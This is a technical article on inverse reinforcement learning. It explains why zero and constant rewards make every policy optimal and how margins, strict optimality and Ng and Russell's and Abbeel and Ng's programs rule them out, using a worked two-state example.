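# Ruling out the zero reward: margin, uniqueness and strict-optimality requirements in goal attribution

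## Why the zero reward makes every policy optimal

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. An observer knows the agent's surroundings, watches what it does, and assumes that it acts optimally or nearly so. The observer then looks for a reward function (a rule assigning numerical payoffs to situations) under which this assumption is true. Ng and Russell (2000) first treated the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They intended it for teaching a machine a skill from demonstrations and for finding out which reward a natural system optimises. The second use is a case of goal attribution, describing a system as pursuing a particular reward or utility function based on its behaviour.

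The zero reward gives an agent the same payoff whatever it does. No policy can do better or worse than another, so every policy is optimal, and the statement "this system maximises some reward" is true of both a chess champion and a falling stone. The zero reward is therefore always a valid solution to this kind of goal attribution, but an uninformative one. Ng and Russell used the term degeneracy for the wider problem that the observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of rewards. They proposed choosing a reward from that set that distinguishes the behaviour from its alternatives.

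### Policies and their values

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward. An environment is an MDP without the reward. A policy specifies the action, or the probability of each action, in each state.

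An environment with two states, s0 and s1, is enough to show the difficulty. In each state, the agent can "stay" where it is or "switch" to the other state. Moves never fail, and γ is 0.5. A deterministic policy picks one action for each state, so there are four deterministic policies.

A state-only reward, R(s), depends only on the state the agent is in. A state-action reward, R(s,a), can also depend on the action it takes there. Ng and Russell derived their characterisation for state-only rewards, and the remaining definitions here also use state-only rewards.

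The value of a policy π from a state s, written V^π(s), is the reward in s plus the expected reward one step later times γ, plus the expected reward two steps later times γ², and so on without end. With γ at 0.5, a payoff of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which comes to 2. The action value is the value of taking some action a once and following π from then on:

Q(s,a) = R(s) + γE[V^π(s′)]

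Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over the states that action a might lead to. A policy is optimal when, in every state, no action has a higher action value than the one the policy chooses.

That test considers only departures that last a single step, but a policy that passes it can't be beaten by longer departures either. Its values satisfy V(s) = max over a of {R(s) + γE[V(s′)]}, and only the optimal value function satisfies that recursion, as Skalse and Abate (2024) set out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

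### The optimality condition

Write the rewards of all the states as a column of numbers, R. For each action a, let P_a be the matrix whose row for state s lists the probabilities of each next state when the agent takes a in s. Let P_π be the matrix built the same way from the policy's own choices, so that its row for s is the row belonging to whatever action π takes there. Ng and Russell proved that a deterministic π is optimal for R exactly when, for every action a,

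(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

where I is the identity matrix and the inequality must hold in every row, that is, in every state.

The value of a policy is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, V^π = R + γP_πV^π. Solving for V^π gives (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, the right-hand part of the formula, so the inverse matrix turns one-step rewards into long-run values. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expand this matrix as the sum I + γP_π + (γP_π)² + …, in which each term follows the policy one step further and discounts once more. The left factor compares the next states under π's action and under a. Row s of P_πV^π is the average value of the next state after π's action in s, row s of P_aV^π is the same average for a, and the condition requires the first to be at least as large as the second.

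The immediate reward R(s) drops out because a state-only reward is the same for every action in s. Each entry on the left is therefore the gap between two action values, Q(s,π(s)) − Q(s,a), divided by γ. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead give the reward on arrival in a state, which makes the entry equal to the gap itself. The choice of convention affects the size of a margin but not the sign of any entry.

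The rewards that pass the test for a given policy make up its feasible reward set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, stress that the set contains many rewards even when the observer knows the policy exactly, so observing the policy for longer does not narrow the set to a single reward.

When R = 0, the left side of the condition is a matrix times a zero vector, so the condition reduces to 0 ≥ 0. This holds for every policy π and every environment, so the zero reward belongs to every feasible set.

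The same goes for every constant reward, by a slightly longer route. Let R pay c in every state, and write **1** for the column of ones, so that R = c**1**. Each row of a transition matrix lists the chances of all possible next states, so each row sums to one, and P**1** = **1** for any such matrix P. It follows that (I − γP_π)**1** = (1 − γ)**1**, and hence that (I − γP_π)⁻¹c**1** = c/(1 − γ) times **1**: the agent collects c for ever, from any starting point. Multiplying by the left factor gives

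(P_π − P_a)**1** · c/(1 − γ) = (**1** − **1**) · c/(1 − γ) = 0.

The result is zero for every action, state and policy. Amin and Singh call the left side v and show that v = γv. When γ lies strictly between 0 and 1, this holds only if v = 0.

### Why "not zero" is too weak

Requiring R ≠ 0 does not solve the problem, because a nonzero constant reward also makes every policy optimal. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study how to learn a reward from several imperfect demonstrators, and they allow only non-negative state-action rewards that sum to one. This excludes the zero reward but still allows the reward that is equal for every state-action pair, which is 1/4 for each of the four pairs in the two-state example. Every policy then collects 1/4 per step, for a value of 1/2 from either state. Kim and colleagues warn that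 a solver may well return such a reward, depending on its objective or on how it breaks ties, and they add further constraints and a selection rule to avoid it.

The point also affects a classification by Komanduru and Honorio. They exclude R = 0 as degenerate because it makes every other policy optimal too, and they sort IRL problems into cases. In the first case, no non-zero reward makes the observed policy optimal. By the calculation above, this case never arises, because a constant reward of 1 is non-zero and makes any policy optimal in any environment.

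Excluding constant rewards helps only partly. Skalse and Abate call a reward trivial (another common word is degenerate) when all policies have equal value under it, and some trivial rewards do not look constant. If the reward may depend on the move from s to s′, choose any function Φ of the state and give each move the reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). In the two-state example, with γ = 1/2, let Φ be 0 in s0 and 2 in s1. Moving from s0 to s1 then gives 1, moving back gives −2, staying in s0 gives 0 and staying in s1 gives −1. An agent that starts in s0, moves to s1 and stays there collects 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 − …, which is 0. An agent that starts in s0 and switches forever collects 1 − 1 + 1/4 − 1/4 + …, which is also 0. The Φ terms cancel in pairs along any path, so the total depends only on the starting state.

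Whether a reward is trivial also depends on the environment. If the "switch" action stopped working, so that both actions left the agent in place, all policies would have equal value under every state-only reward. Forbidding a fixed list of rewards is therefore the wrong remedy. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) identifies the practical defect as the failure of trivial rewards to separate the expert's policy from others, which suggests that the requirement should apply to the comparison between policies.

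Such a demand is a stipulation, and some agents may really be indifferent. An indifferent agent may do anything, including behaving exactly like an agent that cares about reaching s1, so an observer cannot tell the two apart, however much behaviour they see. Amin and Singh conclude that an algorithm guaranteed to recognise indifference must misjudge some agents that have real preferences, so their definition of successful identification accepts any output when the true reward is constant. This seems a reasonable trade-off, but an observer who discards the zero reward is assuming that the agent is not indifferent.

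### Strict optimality and uniqueness

A policy is strictly optimal when its action in every state is better than every alternative, so that Q(s,π(s)) > Q(s,a) for every state s and every action a ≠ π(s). In the matrix condition, "≥" becomes ">" in every row except those where a is the policy's own action, which are always zero. A constant reward fails this stricter condition because it makes every row zero, and the disguised version built from Φ fails too.

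Uniqueness requires the observed policy to be the only optimal one. If optimality means choosing a best action in every state, this is equivalent to strict optimality, which requires each chosen action to be strictly better than every alternative. A strictly optimal policy is the only optimal one, while a tie for best action in any state gives at least two optimal policies. If policies can randomise, a tie gives infinitely many, because any mixture of tied actions is also optimal. A reward therefore has either one optimal policy or infinitely many. A policy that randomises is never the only optimal one, so the uniqueness requirement rules out every reward an observer might propose for it.

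Uniqueness can fail while strict optimality holds if the observer judges policies only by their value from a given starting state. Skalse and Abate note that a policy can have the highest possible expected return and still choose badly in states it never visits. In the two-state example, suppose the reward is 1 in s1 and 0 in s0, and the agent starts in s1. "Always stay" receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step, although staying would be the wrong choice in s0. Judged only by value from s1, it ties with the policy that goes to s1 from any state, so uniqueness fails, but the second policy is still strictly optimal. Strict optimality is the safer requirement because it does not depend on where the agent starts.

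### The four policies of the two-state example

Let the reward be r0 in s0 and r1 in s1. The first policy, "go to s1", switches in s0 and stays in s1. Once in s1, the agent collects r1 forever, so V(s1) = 2r1. From s0 it collects r0 and then half of V(s1), so V(s0) = r0 + r1. In s0, switching leads to s1 and staying leads to s0, so switching is better by half the difference in value, ½(2r1 − r0 − r1) = ½(r1 − r0). In s1, staying is better than switching by the same amount. "Go to s1" is optimal when r1 is at least r0, and strictly optimal exactly when r1 exceeds r0.

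The same steps give the other three rows below. "Lead" means the action value of the policy's own action minus that of the alternative.

| Policy | V(s0) | V(s1) | Lead in s0 | Lead in s1 | Optimal when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to s1 | r0 + r1 | 2r1 | (r1 − r0)/2 | (r1 − r0)/2 | r1 ≥ r0 (strictly if r1 > r0) |
| Go to s0 | 2r0 | r0 + r1 | (r0 − r1)/2 | (r0 − r1)/2 | r0 ≥ r1 (strictly if r0 > r1) |
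| Always stay | 2r0 | 2r1 | r0 − r1 | r1 − r0 | r0 = r1 only |
| Always switch | (4r0 + 2r1)/3 | (2r0 + 4r1)/3 | (r1 − r0)/3 | (r0 − r1)/3 | r0 = r1 only |

In the last two rows, the leads have opposite signs. Staying in s0 is optimal only if r0 ≥ r1, and staying in s1 is optimal only if r1 ≥ r0, so a policy that always stays is optimal only if r0 = r1. The same is true of a policy that always switches. When r0 = r1, all four policies are optimal, but none is strictly optimal.

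Strictness thus excludes two of the four policies, because no state-only reward makes "always stay" or "always switch" strictly optimal. The requirement R ≠ 0 excludes none of them, since r0 = r1 = 1 satisfies it and makes all four optimal. Requiring R to be non-constant excludes the same two policies as strictness here, but only because there are just two states. Suppose there were a third state, s2, with the same reward as s1, a lower reward in s0, and an agent that could move freely between states. The reward would not be constant, yet an agent that stays in s1 would do as well as one that moves between s1 and s2.

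### Margins and the scale of the reward

A margin is the amount by which the observed action or policy beats its alternatives. Strictness requires only a positive margin, and requiring a large one is meaningful only once the scale of the reward is fixed. With r0 = 0 and r1 = 1, "go to s1" has a margin of 0.5 in both states. Paying the agent in cents instead of dollars makes r1 = 100 and the margin 50, but doesn't change the agent's reasons for acting. Amin and Singh prove that for any positive α and any constant c, the rewards R and αR + c have the same optimal policies in every environment, because c cancels out of the inequality and α multiplies both sides. Requiring a margin of at least 1, or of at least a million, is therefore no stronger than requiring a positive one, since the observer can always multiply R until it passes.

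Even a very small reward can be informative. A reward of one billionth in s1 and zero in s0 is very close to the zero reward, but it makes "go to s1" strictly optimal. Swapping the two rewards makes the opposite policy strictly optimal. The zero reward is uninformative because it is the same in every state, while rewards close to it can differ between states.

A margin is meaningful only if the observer fixes the scale of the rewards, which can be done in several ways. Komanduru and Honorio require the absolute values of the rewards to sum to one and then require a margin β in the matrix condition. The margin matters because an observer usually has to estimate the transition probabilities from data. In their bound, the number of samples that guarantees a correct reward grows as 1/β², so halving the margin quadruples the data needed. Kim and colleagues likewise point out that the amounts by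 which their demonstrators may fall short of optimal must be rescaled if the rewards are put on a different scale.

The size of the action-value lead depends on how rewards are scaled. Take "go to s1" again. If the absolute rewards must sum to one, the pair (0, 1) gives a lead of 1/2. The pair (1, 2) adds 1 to both rewards and leaves the incentives unchanged, but the rule rescales it to (1/3, 2/3), which gives a lead of 1/6. If instead no single reward may exceed 1 in absolute value, (−1, 1) is allowed and the lead rises to 1. Amin and Singh avoid the problem with added constants by shifting and rescaling every non-constant reward so that its lowest entry is 0 and its highest is 1, and by representing all constant rewards by zero. The two-state example then has just three rewards, (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the last two each give their policy a lead of 1/2.

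Lazzati and Metelli meet the same problem when they average over a feasible set. The set is unbounded, so averaging over it requires a bound. A common choice is to treat all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, and they show that this apparently neutral choice favours some policies over others. State-only rewards in the two-state example give an extreme case. If r0 and r1 are drawn at random from that range, "go to s1" is optimal half the time, "go to s0" is optimal the other half, and "always stay" is optimal with probability zero, because it requires r0 to equal r1 exactly.

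"Always stay" may not deserve to be excluded. It is a regular way to behave, and it is ruled out because rewards may depend only on the state. If the reward could also depend on the action, giving 1 for "stay" and 0 for "switch" would make "always stay" strictly optimal. A requirement on rewards, such as a margin, norm or uniqueness condition, excludes a behaviour only if no permitted reward meets the requirement for it. If every policy keeps at least one such reward, the requirement only reduces the number of rewards an observer may attribute to each policy.

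## Ng and Russell's linear program: the widest one-step margin and a penalty on size

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell kept every feasible reward, including zero, and ranked them. They had considered requiring a unique optimal policy instead. As Vaidyanath recounts in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the paper, they objected that this would exclude the zero reward but allow rewards arbitrarily close to it. That objection is weak, since a reward close to zero can still be informative. The size of the feasible set is a better reason for ranking, because many rewards would remain even under the uniqueness requirement.

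### The terms of the program

The ranking takes the form of a linear program, which maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. The unknowns are the rewards of the N states. Fischer (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, writes the program out for a policy that takes the same action, a₁, in every state. This loses no generality, since the observer can rename the actions separately in each state. The task is to maximise

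Σᵢ min over a ≠ a₁ of {(P_a₁(i) − P_a(i))(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R} − λ‖R‖₁

subject to the optimality inequality and to |Rᵢ| ≤ R_max for every state i.

Here P_a(i) is row i of P_a, and the expression in braces is the gap in next-state value between the observed action and a. The minimum selects the best alternative action in state i. The sum therefore adds up, over all states, the smallest possible loss from taking one wrong action and then returning to the policy.

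The second term subtracts λ times the L1 norm of R, which is the sum of the absolute values of the rewards. The observer chooses λ, which must be non-negative. Each reward must lie between −R_max and R_max.

Juneja (2020), reviewing the paper, asked how this could be a linear program when it has a minimum inside a maximisation. The standard trick is to give each state an extra unknown tᵢ, require tᵢ to be no larger than any of the gaps in that state, and maximise the sum of the tᵢ. At the best solution, each tᵢ equals the smallest gap in its state. A similar substitution deals with the absolute values. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, use this trick to write the program in about thirty lines of Python, and recommend it particularly to psychologists and neuroscientists. The program is convex, so any local optimum is also a global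 one, whereas most later IRL methods search for a local optimum and may give a different answer on a second run.

### Solving it for "go to s1"

In the two-state example, the gap in next-state value for "go to s1" is r1 − r0 in both states. With R_max = 1, the program is to maximise

2(r1 − r0) − λ(|r0| + |r1|)

with r1 ≥ r0 and both rewards between −1 and 1.

Each unit that r1 rises above zero adds 2 to the total through the first term and subtracts λ through the second. Lowering r0 below zero has the same effect. If λ is less than 2, both changes increase the total all the way to the cap, so the answer is (−1, 1), with a total of 4 − 2λ. If λ is more than 2, both changes reduce the total, so the answer is (0, 0). The size penalty can thus bring back the zero reward, which the margin was meant to rule out. At λ = 2, zero ties with every reward that has r0 between −1 and 0 and r1 between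 0 and 1.

Each part of the program has its own job, and the example shows what happens without it:

- Without the gap term, only −λ(|r0| + |r1|) remains, and zero is the best reward for any positive λ. If λ is zero as well, there is nothing to maximise and any feasible reward will do, which is the starting difficulty that Parr (2024) describes in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a set of lecture slides.
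- Without the cap, and with λ below 2, the total grows without limit as r1 rises and r0 falls, so the program has no solution.
- Without the optimality constraint, a large gap in one state could make up for a negative gap in another, and the program might return a reward under which the observed policy is not optimal.
- Without the penalty, the program returns (−1, 1), which makes "go to s1" strictly optimal.

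The gap term alone rules out the zero reward here, and the penalty can only counteract that term.

By contrast, "always stay" and "always switch" are optimal only when r0 = r1, so every gap is zero and any positive λ makes (0, 0) the only solution. The program does not reject these policies, or any others, because the zero reward is always feasible.

### The threshold for λ

Fischer reports that Ng and Russell found a value λ₀ above which the best R is zero and below which it stays well away from zero. They suggested setting λ just under λ₀ to get the simplest reward that is not zero everywhere.

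The jump occurs because doubling every reward doubles both the gaps and the norm. If any feasible reward has a positive total, scaling it up improves the total until some entry reaches R_max. If none has a positive total, zero is best. No λ gives a small nonzero reward a higher total than both zero and larger multiples of that reward. For the same reason, the size of R_max hardly matters, and Zhu and colleagues tell users to pick any positive number they like.

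Zhu and colleagues also give a formula for a value of λ at and above which zero is a best solution. The value is the largest absolute slope of the gap term at R = 0 with respect to any state's reward. Where the minimum creates a kink, several sets of slopes are available, and the formula uses the set whose largest absolute slope is smallest. In the example, the slopes are −2 and 2, so the formula gives 2. In practice, they find a suitable λ by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval that contains the threshold.

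The threshold of 2 depends on how the program is written. Fischer first states the heuristic in action values, which multiplies every gap by γ, and then gives the full program without that factor. In action values, the threshold in the example would be 1. The threshold also grows as states are added in which the same reward produces a gap, so a λ that worked in one environment is a poor guide to the λ needed in another.

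If the observer instead subtracted μ(r0² + r1²), with no cap, the best reward would be (−1/μ, 1/μ), which shrinks as μ grows but never reaches zero. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a quadratic descendant of the 2000 program, in which the observed action must beat every alternative by at least one unit and slack variables absorb any shortfall. The zero reward falls short by a full unit against every alternative in every state.

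### Sparse rewards

The L1 norm is supposed to encourage a sparse reward, one that is zero in most states, but in the two-state example it does so only at the tie. The solution jumps from (−1, 1) to (0, 0) and skips (0, 1), the reward most people would write down first for an agent that wants to be in s1. The same thing happens in any environment with two states and two actions. A constant reward produces no gaps between the actions' values, so the slopes for the two states must be equal in size and opposite in sign, and both reach the threshold at the same penalty weight.

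Three states are enough for the penalty to do its work. Suppose the agent can move from any state to any state, γ is still 0.5, and the agent always goes to s2. The strongest rival is the better of s0 and s1, the gap is r2 − max(r0, r1) in each of the three states, and the program maximises

3(r2 − max(r0, r1)) − λ(|r0| + |r1| + |r2|).

Raising r2 by one unit adds 3 to the margin term and λ to the penalty. Lowering the other two rewards by one unit each also adds 3 to the margin term, but only if both go down, which adds 2λ to the penalty. The optimal reward is therefore (−1, −1, 1) for λ below 1.5, (0, 0, 1) for λ between 1.5 and 3, and zero for λ above 3. A λ just under 3 gives the sparse reward, as Ng and Russell intended.

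The observer could have reached (0, 0, 1) without any penalty. Zhu and colleagues mention that someone who knows the rewards are non-negative may replace the cap with 0 ≤ R ≤ R_max. With that constraint and λ = 0, the three-state program returns (0, 0, 1) and the two-state program returns (0, 1). The shape of the cap therefore affects the answer, though its size is unimportant.

Setting λ just under the threshold has a drawback that the paper's examples don't show. It appears in an environment made of two separate rooms. The first is the two-state example, and the second is a copy in which "switch" works only one time in three and otherwise leaves the agent in place. In both rooms the agent heads for one particular state and stays there. The total gap in the second room is r1 − r0, half of what the same rewards would give in the first. The threshold for the whole environment is 2, but the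 second room's rewards drop to zero as soon as λ exceeds 1. With λ at 1.9, the program returns (−1, 1) in the first room and (0, 0) in the second. These rewards make the agent indifferent in the room where it has less control, even though its behaviour was equally consistent in both. A reward that is "not zero everywhere" may therefore still leave much of the observed policy unexplained.

### Large state spaces and sampled behaviour

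The program needs one unknown for each state, which is impossible when the state is continuous, such as a position and a velocity. Ng and Russell's second version therefore writes the reward as a weighted sum of fixed features, R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s). Values are linear in the reward, so the policy's value is a sum, with the same weights, of its values when each feature is used as the reward. The unknowns are now the d weights, and the observer tests the optimality condition only on a finite sample of states.

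With a restricted set of features, zero may be the only expressible reward that makes the policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore replaced the optimality constraint with a penalty. Each gap x enters the sum as p(x), where p(x) = x if x is positive or zero and p(x) = 2x if it is negative, so shortfalls count double. If the agent's action leads by one unit in three sampled states and falls short by one unit in a fourth, the total is 3 − 2 = 1, which is higher than the zero reward's total of 0. The program then returns a nonzero reward, even though the agent's action is suboptimal under it in the fourth state. Fischer describes the 2 as a heuristic choice. A larger number would make the program less likely to accept such a shortfall in exchange for a nonzero reward.

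Fischer's statement of this version has no λ or L1 norm. It limits size only by requiring each weight to lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying a feature by ten lets it contribute ten times as much reward. The best reward also depends on which states are sampled, as the two-state example shows when each state has one feature and the agent always stays. If the sample contains both states, any difference between r0 and r1 produces a lead in one state and an equal shortfall in the other. The shortfall is doubled and outweighs the lead, so only constant rewards are best. If the sample contains only s1, the best reward is (−1, 1), and the agent appears to want s1.

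In the third version, the observer has no list of the agent's actions in every state, only sampled trajectories (records of the states it passed through). The method no longer compares single actions. It estimates the value of whole policies from a fixed starting state, by averaging what each feature would have paid along simulated runs, and it proceeds in a loop:

1. Start with one randomly chosen policy for comparison.
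2. Find the weights that maximise the sum of p(value of the observed behaviour − value of the comparison policy) over all comparison policies so far.
3. Compute an optimal policy for the resulting reward, add it to the comparison set, and return to step 2.

The loop ends when the observer finds the reward satisfactory. It requires a simulator and a method for finding an optimal policy for any given reward. Parr calls this version a "not very practical/efficient but still important first step".

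Evaluating policies from a single starting state also changes which ones are attributed a goal. Suppose the agent starts in s0 and always stays, and the first comparison policy is "go to s1". The agent's policy has value 2r0 and the comparison policy has value r0 + r1. The difference is r0 − r1, so the best reward is (1, −1). The first version of the program could give the agent's policy only the zero reward. The third attributes to the agent a desire for s0, because the agent never leaves s0 and so its behaviour in s1 is never observed.

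### The experiments

Ng and Russell tested the three versions on problems with a known reward. They computed or simulated optimal behaviour, hid the reward from their method, and compared the reward it returned with the true one. Course slides on *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* give the settings.

Ng and Russell's first problem was a 5 × 5 grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left square, chooses among four compass directions, and moves in a random direction 30% of the time. The upper-right square gives a reward of 1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, Shaz-5's replication on GitHub, obtained a reward close to the true one from a trained agent's policy. The Gradient's introductory article *Learning from humans* reproduces the original results and notes that the recovered reward becomes simpler as λ grows.

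The second problem was the mountain car, a standard test in which a car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill. The car's state is its position and velocity, and it loses 1 point for every step until it arrives. The candidate rewards were weighted sums of 26 evenly spaced bell-shaped functions, which Shaz-5 describes as depending on position alone. Shaz-5 found that the method captured the structure of the true reward in this uphill task. In a variant, the goal was at the bottom of the valley, the reward was 1 there and 0 elsewhere, and γ was 0.99.

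For sampled trajectories, Ng and Russell used a continuous version of the grid, a unit square in which each action moves the agent 0.2 in some direction, with noise of up to 0.1 in each coordinate. The true reward was 1 in a corner region with sides of 0.2 and 0 elsewhere, γ was 0.9, and the features were a 15 × 15 array of bell-shaped functions. They ran 5,000 trajectories of 30 steps for each policy. The optimal policy for the recovered reward disagreed with the true optimal policy in 3% to 10% of cases, but scored about as well under the true reward. That is a success for teaching a machine the task, but weaker evidence that the method found what the agent was pursuing, since policies that choose different actions can score about equally under the true reward.

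Zhu and colleagues ran the original program on a larger grid, 16 × 16, with a fifth action for staying put and a 10% chance of a random move. With λ = 2 and R_max = 100, it took 1.65 seconds. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 would mean proportional, and a random reward would score about 0), and its optimal policy matched the true policy in 94% of states. The constraint guarantees that the observed policy is optimal under the recovered reward, so the other 6%, about 15 squares, are probably states where actions tied and the solver picked a different one. The program can leave some states with no margin because it maximises the sum of the margins over all states, not the margin in each state.

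They also considered an agent that chases one target after another, so its actions conflict when treated as a single policy. The original program is then likely to return a zero reward, which they call useless to researchers. They therefore cut the record into segments and fit a separate reward to each, using only the states visited in that segment. This works if something outside the program fixes the cuts, as in their example, where they supplied the times at which the target moved. An observer free to choose the cuts could explain even "always switch" as a desire for s1, then for s0, then for s1 again.

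### What the data support

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls its selection criteria "natural heuristics", which is fair, because only the optimality inequality follows from the observations, and then only if the agent acts optimally and the observer knows the transition probabilities. Komanduru and Honorio describe the rest as choices that allowed the program to have a unique solution. According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell acknowledged that other heuristics might be useful.

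Choosing the widest margin is harmless in the two-state example. Every reward with r1 > r0 is a rescaled and shifted copy of every other, so (−1, 1) and (0, 1) attribute the same preferences to the agent. With three states, the choice can matter. If an agent always goes to s2, its behaviour doesn't show whether it would prefer s0 or s1 if s2 were closed. The reward (0, 0.5, 1) fits this behaviour and implies that the agent would choose s1. The program instead returns (−1, −1, 1) or (0, 0, 1), both of which imply that the agent would be indifferent. That indifference comes entirely from the heuristics. The gap depends on the best alternative to s2, so the program widens it most by lowering all the alternatives to the same level.

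The case for the penalty depends on what "simple" means. The survey *Inverse Optimization* (2021) says that the penalty favours rewards of small magnitude, while The Gradient stresses that it favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. Small magnitude can't be evidence of anything, because the unit of reward is arbitrary. Sparsity expresses a substantive belief, that the agent cares about a few states and treats the rest alike, but it changes when a constant is added to every reward. The rewards (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 2) give the agent identical incentives, but the first has one non-zero entry and the second has three.

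That belief suited the experiments, because in each one the true reward took one value in a goal region and another everywhere else. A method that favours such rewards had an advantage there, so the results are weak evidence of how it would do on other kinds of goal. The belief suits one of the paper's motivations less well. Ng and Russell wanted to study animals that weigh several things at once, such as a foraging bee that balances nectar against flight time and the risk from wind and predators. Such a bee's reward may vary across almost every state, and a λ just under the threshold would tend to erase most of that variation.

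## Margins over comparison policies in apprenticeship learning

Ng and Russell's linear program measured what an agent would lose by taking one wrong action. Apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a task by watching an expert, compares whole policies. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng looked for a reward under which the expert beats every policy on a list by the largest possible margin. Their method adds policies to the list as it runs. Whether this margin excludes a behaviour depends on which policies are on the list.

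### Visit counts and the margin step

As Ng and Russell did for large state spaces, Abbeel and Ng write the reward as a weighted sum of k known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). They assume each feature lies between 0 and 1. For a policy π, they define μ(π) as the vector of expected discounted feature totals, so the policy's value from the starting state is w·μ(π). Two policies with the same μ therefore have the same value under every reward of this form, even if they behave very differently.

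In the two-state example, suppose the agent starts in s0 and each state has its own feature, so that the totals are discounted visit counts. "Go to s1" has counts (1, 1), because it visits s0 once at the start and s1 at every later step, for a discounted count of 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1. Every policy's counts add up to 2, because the agent is in exactly one state at each step.

Given the expert's counts μ_E and the counts μ_j of the policies on the list, the margin step is to maximise t subject to

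w·μ_E ≥ w·μ_j + t for every j, and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1,

where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and the bound on it fixes the scale of the reward. The zero reward satisfies the constraints with t = 0, and so does a constant reward in the example, so a positive t excludes both.

With one policy on the list, the best w points from that policy's counts towards the expert's, and t is the distance between them. With several, t is the distance from μ_E to the nearest mixture of the listed policies. For "go to s1" the margins are:

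| Comparison policy | Visits to s0 and s1 | Margin of "go to s1" |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | (2, 0) | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Random action | (1.5, 0.5) | √2/2 ≈ 0.71 |
| Always switch | (4/3, 2/3) | √2/3 ≈ 0.47 |

The best reward is the same in all three rows, about −0.71 in s0 and 0.71 in s1. The margin is three times as wide in the first row as in the last only because "always stay" is less like the expert. A wide margin is therefore not evidence that the agent cares a lot about s1.

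### The loop

Abbeel and Ng use the margin step in Ng and Russell's loop for sampled trajectories. The loop starts with one randomly chosen comparison policy, and each round adds an optimal policy for the latest reward. Ng and Russell stopped when the observer found the reward satisfactory, whereas Abbeel and Ng stop when the widest margin t is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε. They prove that this happens after on the order of k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)) rounds.

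Suppose the expert follows "go to s1" and the list starts with "always stay". In the first round, the margin is √2 and the reward favours s1. The optimal policy for that reward is "go to s1", so it joins the list, the margin drops to 0 and the loop stops. A margin of 0 means the method has succeeded, because some mixture of the listed policies matches the expert's counts. At that point, the zero reward solves the margin step as well as any other reward. The margin excludes the zero reward only in earlier rounds, when no mixture of the listed policies matches those counts.

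### Performance without recovery

When the loop stops, the learner can pick the mixture of listed policies whose counts μ̃ lie closest to the expert's, at a distance of at most ε. It draws one policy from the mixture at the start and follows it throughout. For any w with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1,

|w·μ̃ − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ̃ − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε.

This holds for every such reward at once, including the true one, so the learner never has to identify the true reward. Abbeel and Ng say that their method need not recover the expert's reward. Objectives of this kind are still in use. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that one of them bounds the learner's shortfall under every reward in a chosen class.

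Now let the demonstrator follow "always switch", which only a constant state-only reward makes optimal. Its counts are (4/3, 2/3). Against "always stay" it has a margin of 2√2/3, or about 0.94, under a reward that favours s1. That looks like evidence of a goal, but the next round removes it. The optimal policy for that reward is "go to s1". Once it is on the list, and with d standing for w₁ − w₀, the constraints become

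2d/3 ≥ t and −d/3 ≥ t.

A positive d violates the second constraint for any positive t, and a negative d violates the first, so the best t is 0. If the list had started with "go to s1", the first margin would have been √2/3 and the reward would have favoured s0. An observer who stopped after one round could report either preference, depending on which policy the method drew first.

The learner ends up with a mixture that follows "always stay" one time in three and "go to s1" otherwise. Its counts are (4/3, 2/3), so it earns what the demonstrator earns under any state-only reward, yet it moves at most once, while the demonstrator never stops moving. The learner still meets Abbeel and Ng's aim of performing as well as the expert. But the final margin doesn't help with goal attribution, because it is 0 whether the demonstrator follows "always switch" or "go to s1". The counts of "go to s1" are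 at one end of the achievable range, where some reward makes them the best available, whereas those of "always switch" are in the middle.

Abbeel and Ng's experiments measure performance too. They divided a 128 × 128 grid into 64 blocks, gave a few blocks random positive rewards, and showed the learner demonstrations by an optimal expert. The learner came close to the expert's score after a handful of demonstrations, while methods that copied the expert's actions needed far more. The number of demonstrations they give as sufficient, 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ) for a failure probability δ, is much more conservative. In the two-state example, the formula gives about 7,000 at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, although one demonstration would be enough because nothing in that example is random.

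Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a driving simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The method produced driving that looked like each style. The recovered weights mostly make sense. For example, the weight for collisions was −0.08 in the "nice" style and 0.23 in the "nasty" one. Another style was to drive off the road on the right and return only to hit cars in the right lane. The driver spent 71% of the time off the road, but the weight for the right lane (0.0590) was slightly higher than the weight for the off-road strip (0.0564). The weights of nine features missing from the published table may explain this. Abbeel and Ng claim no guarantee for the weights.

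### A margin that grows with the difference

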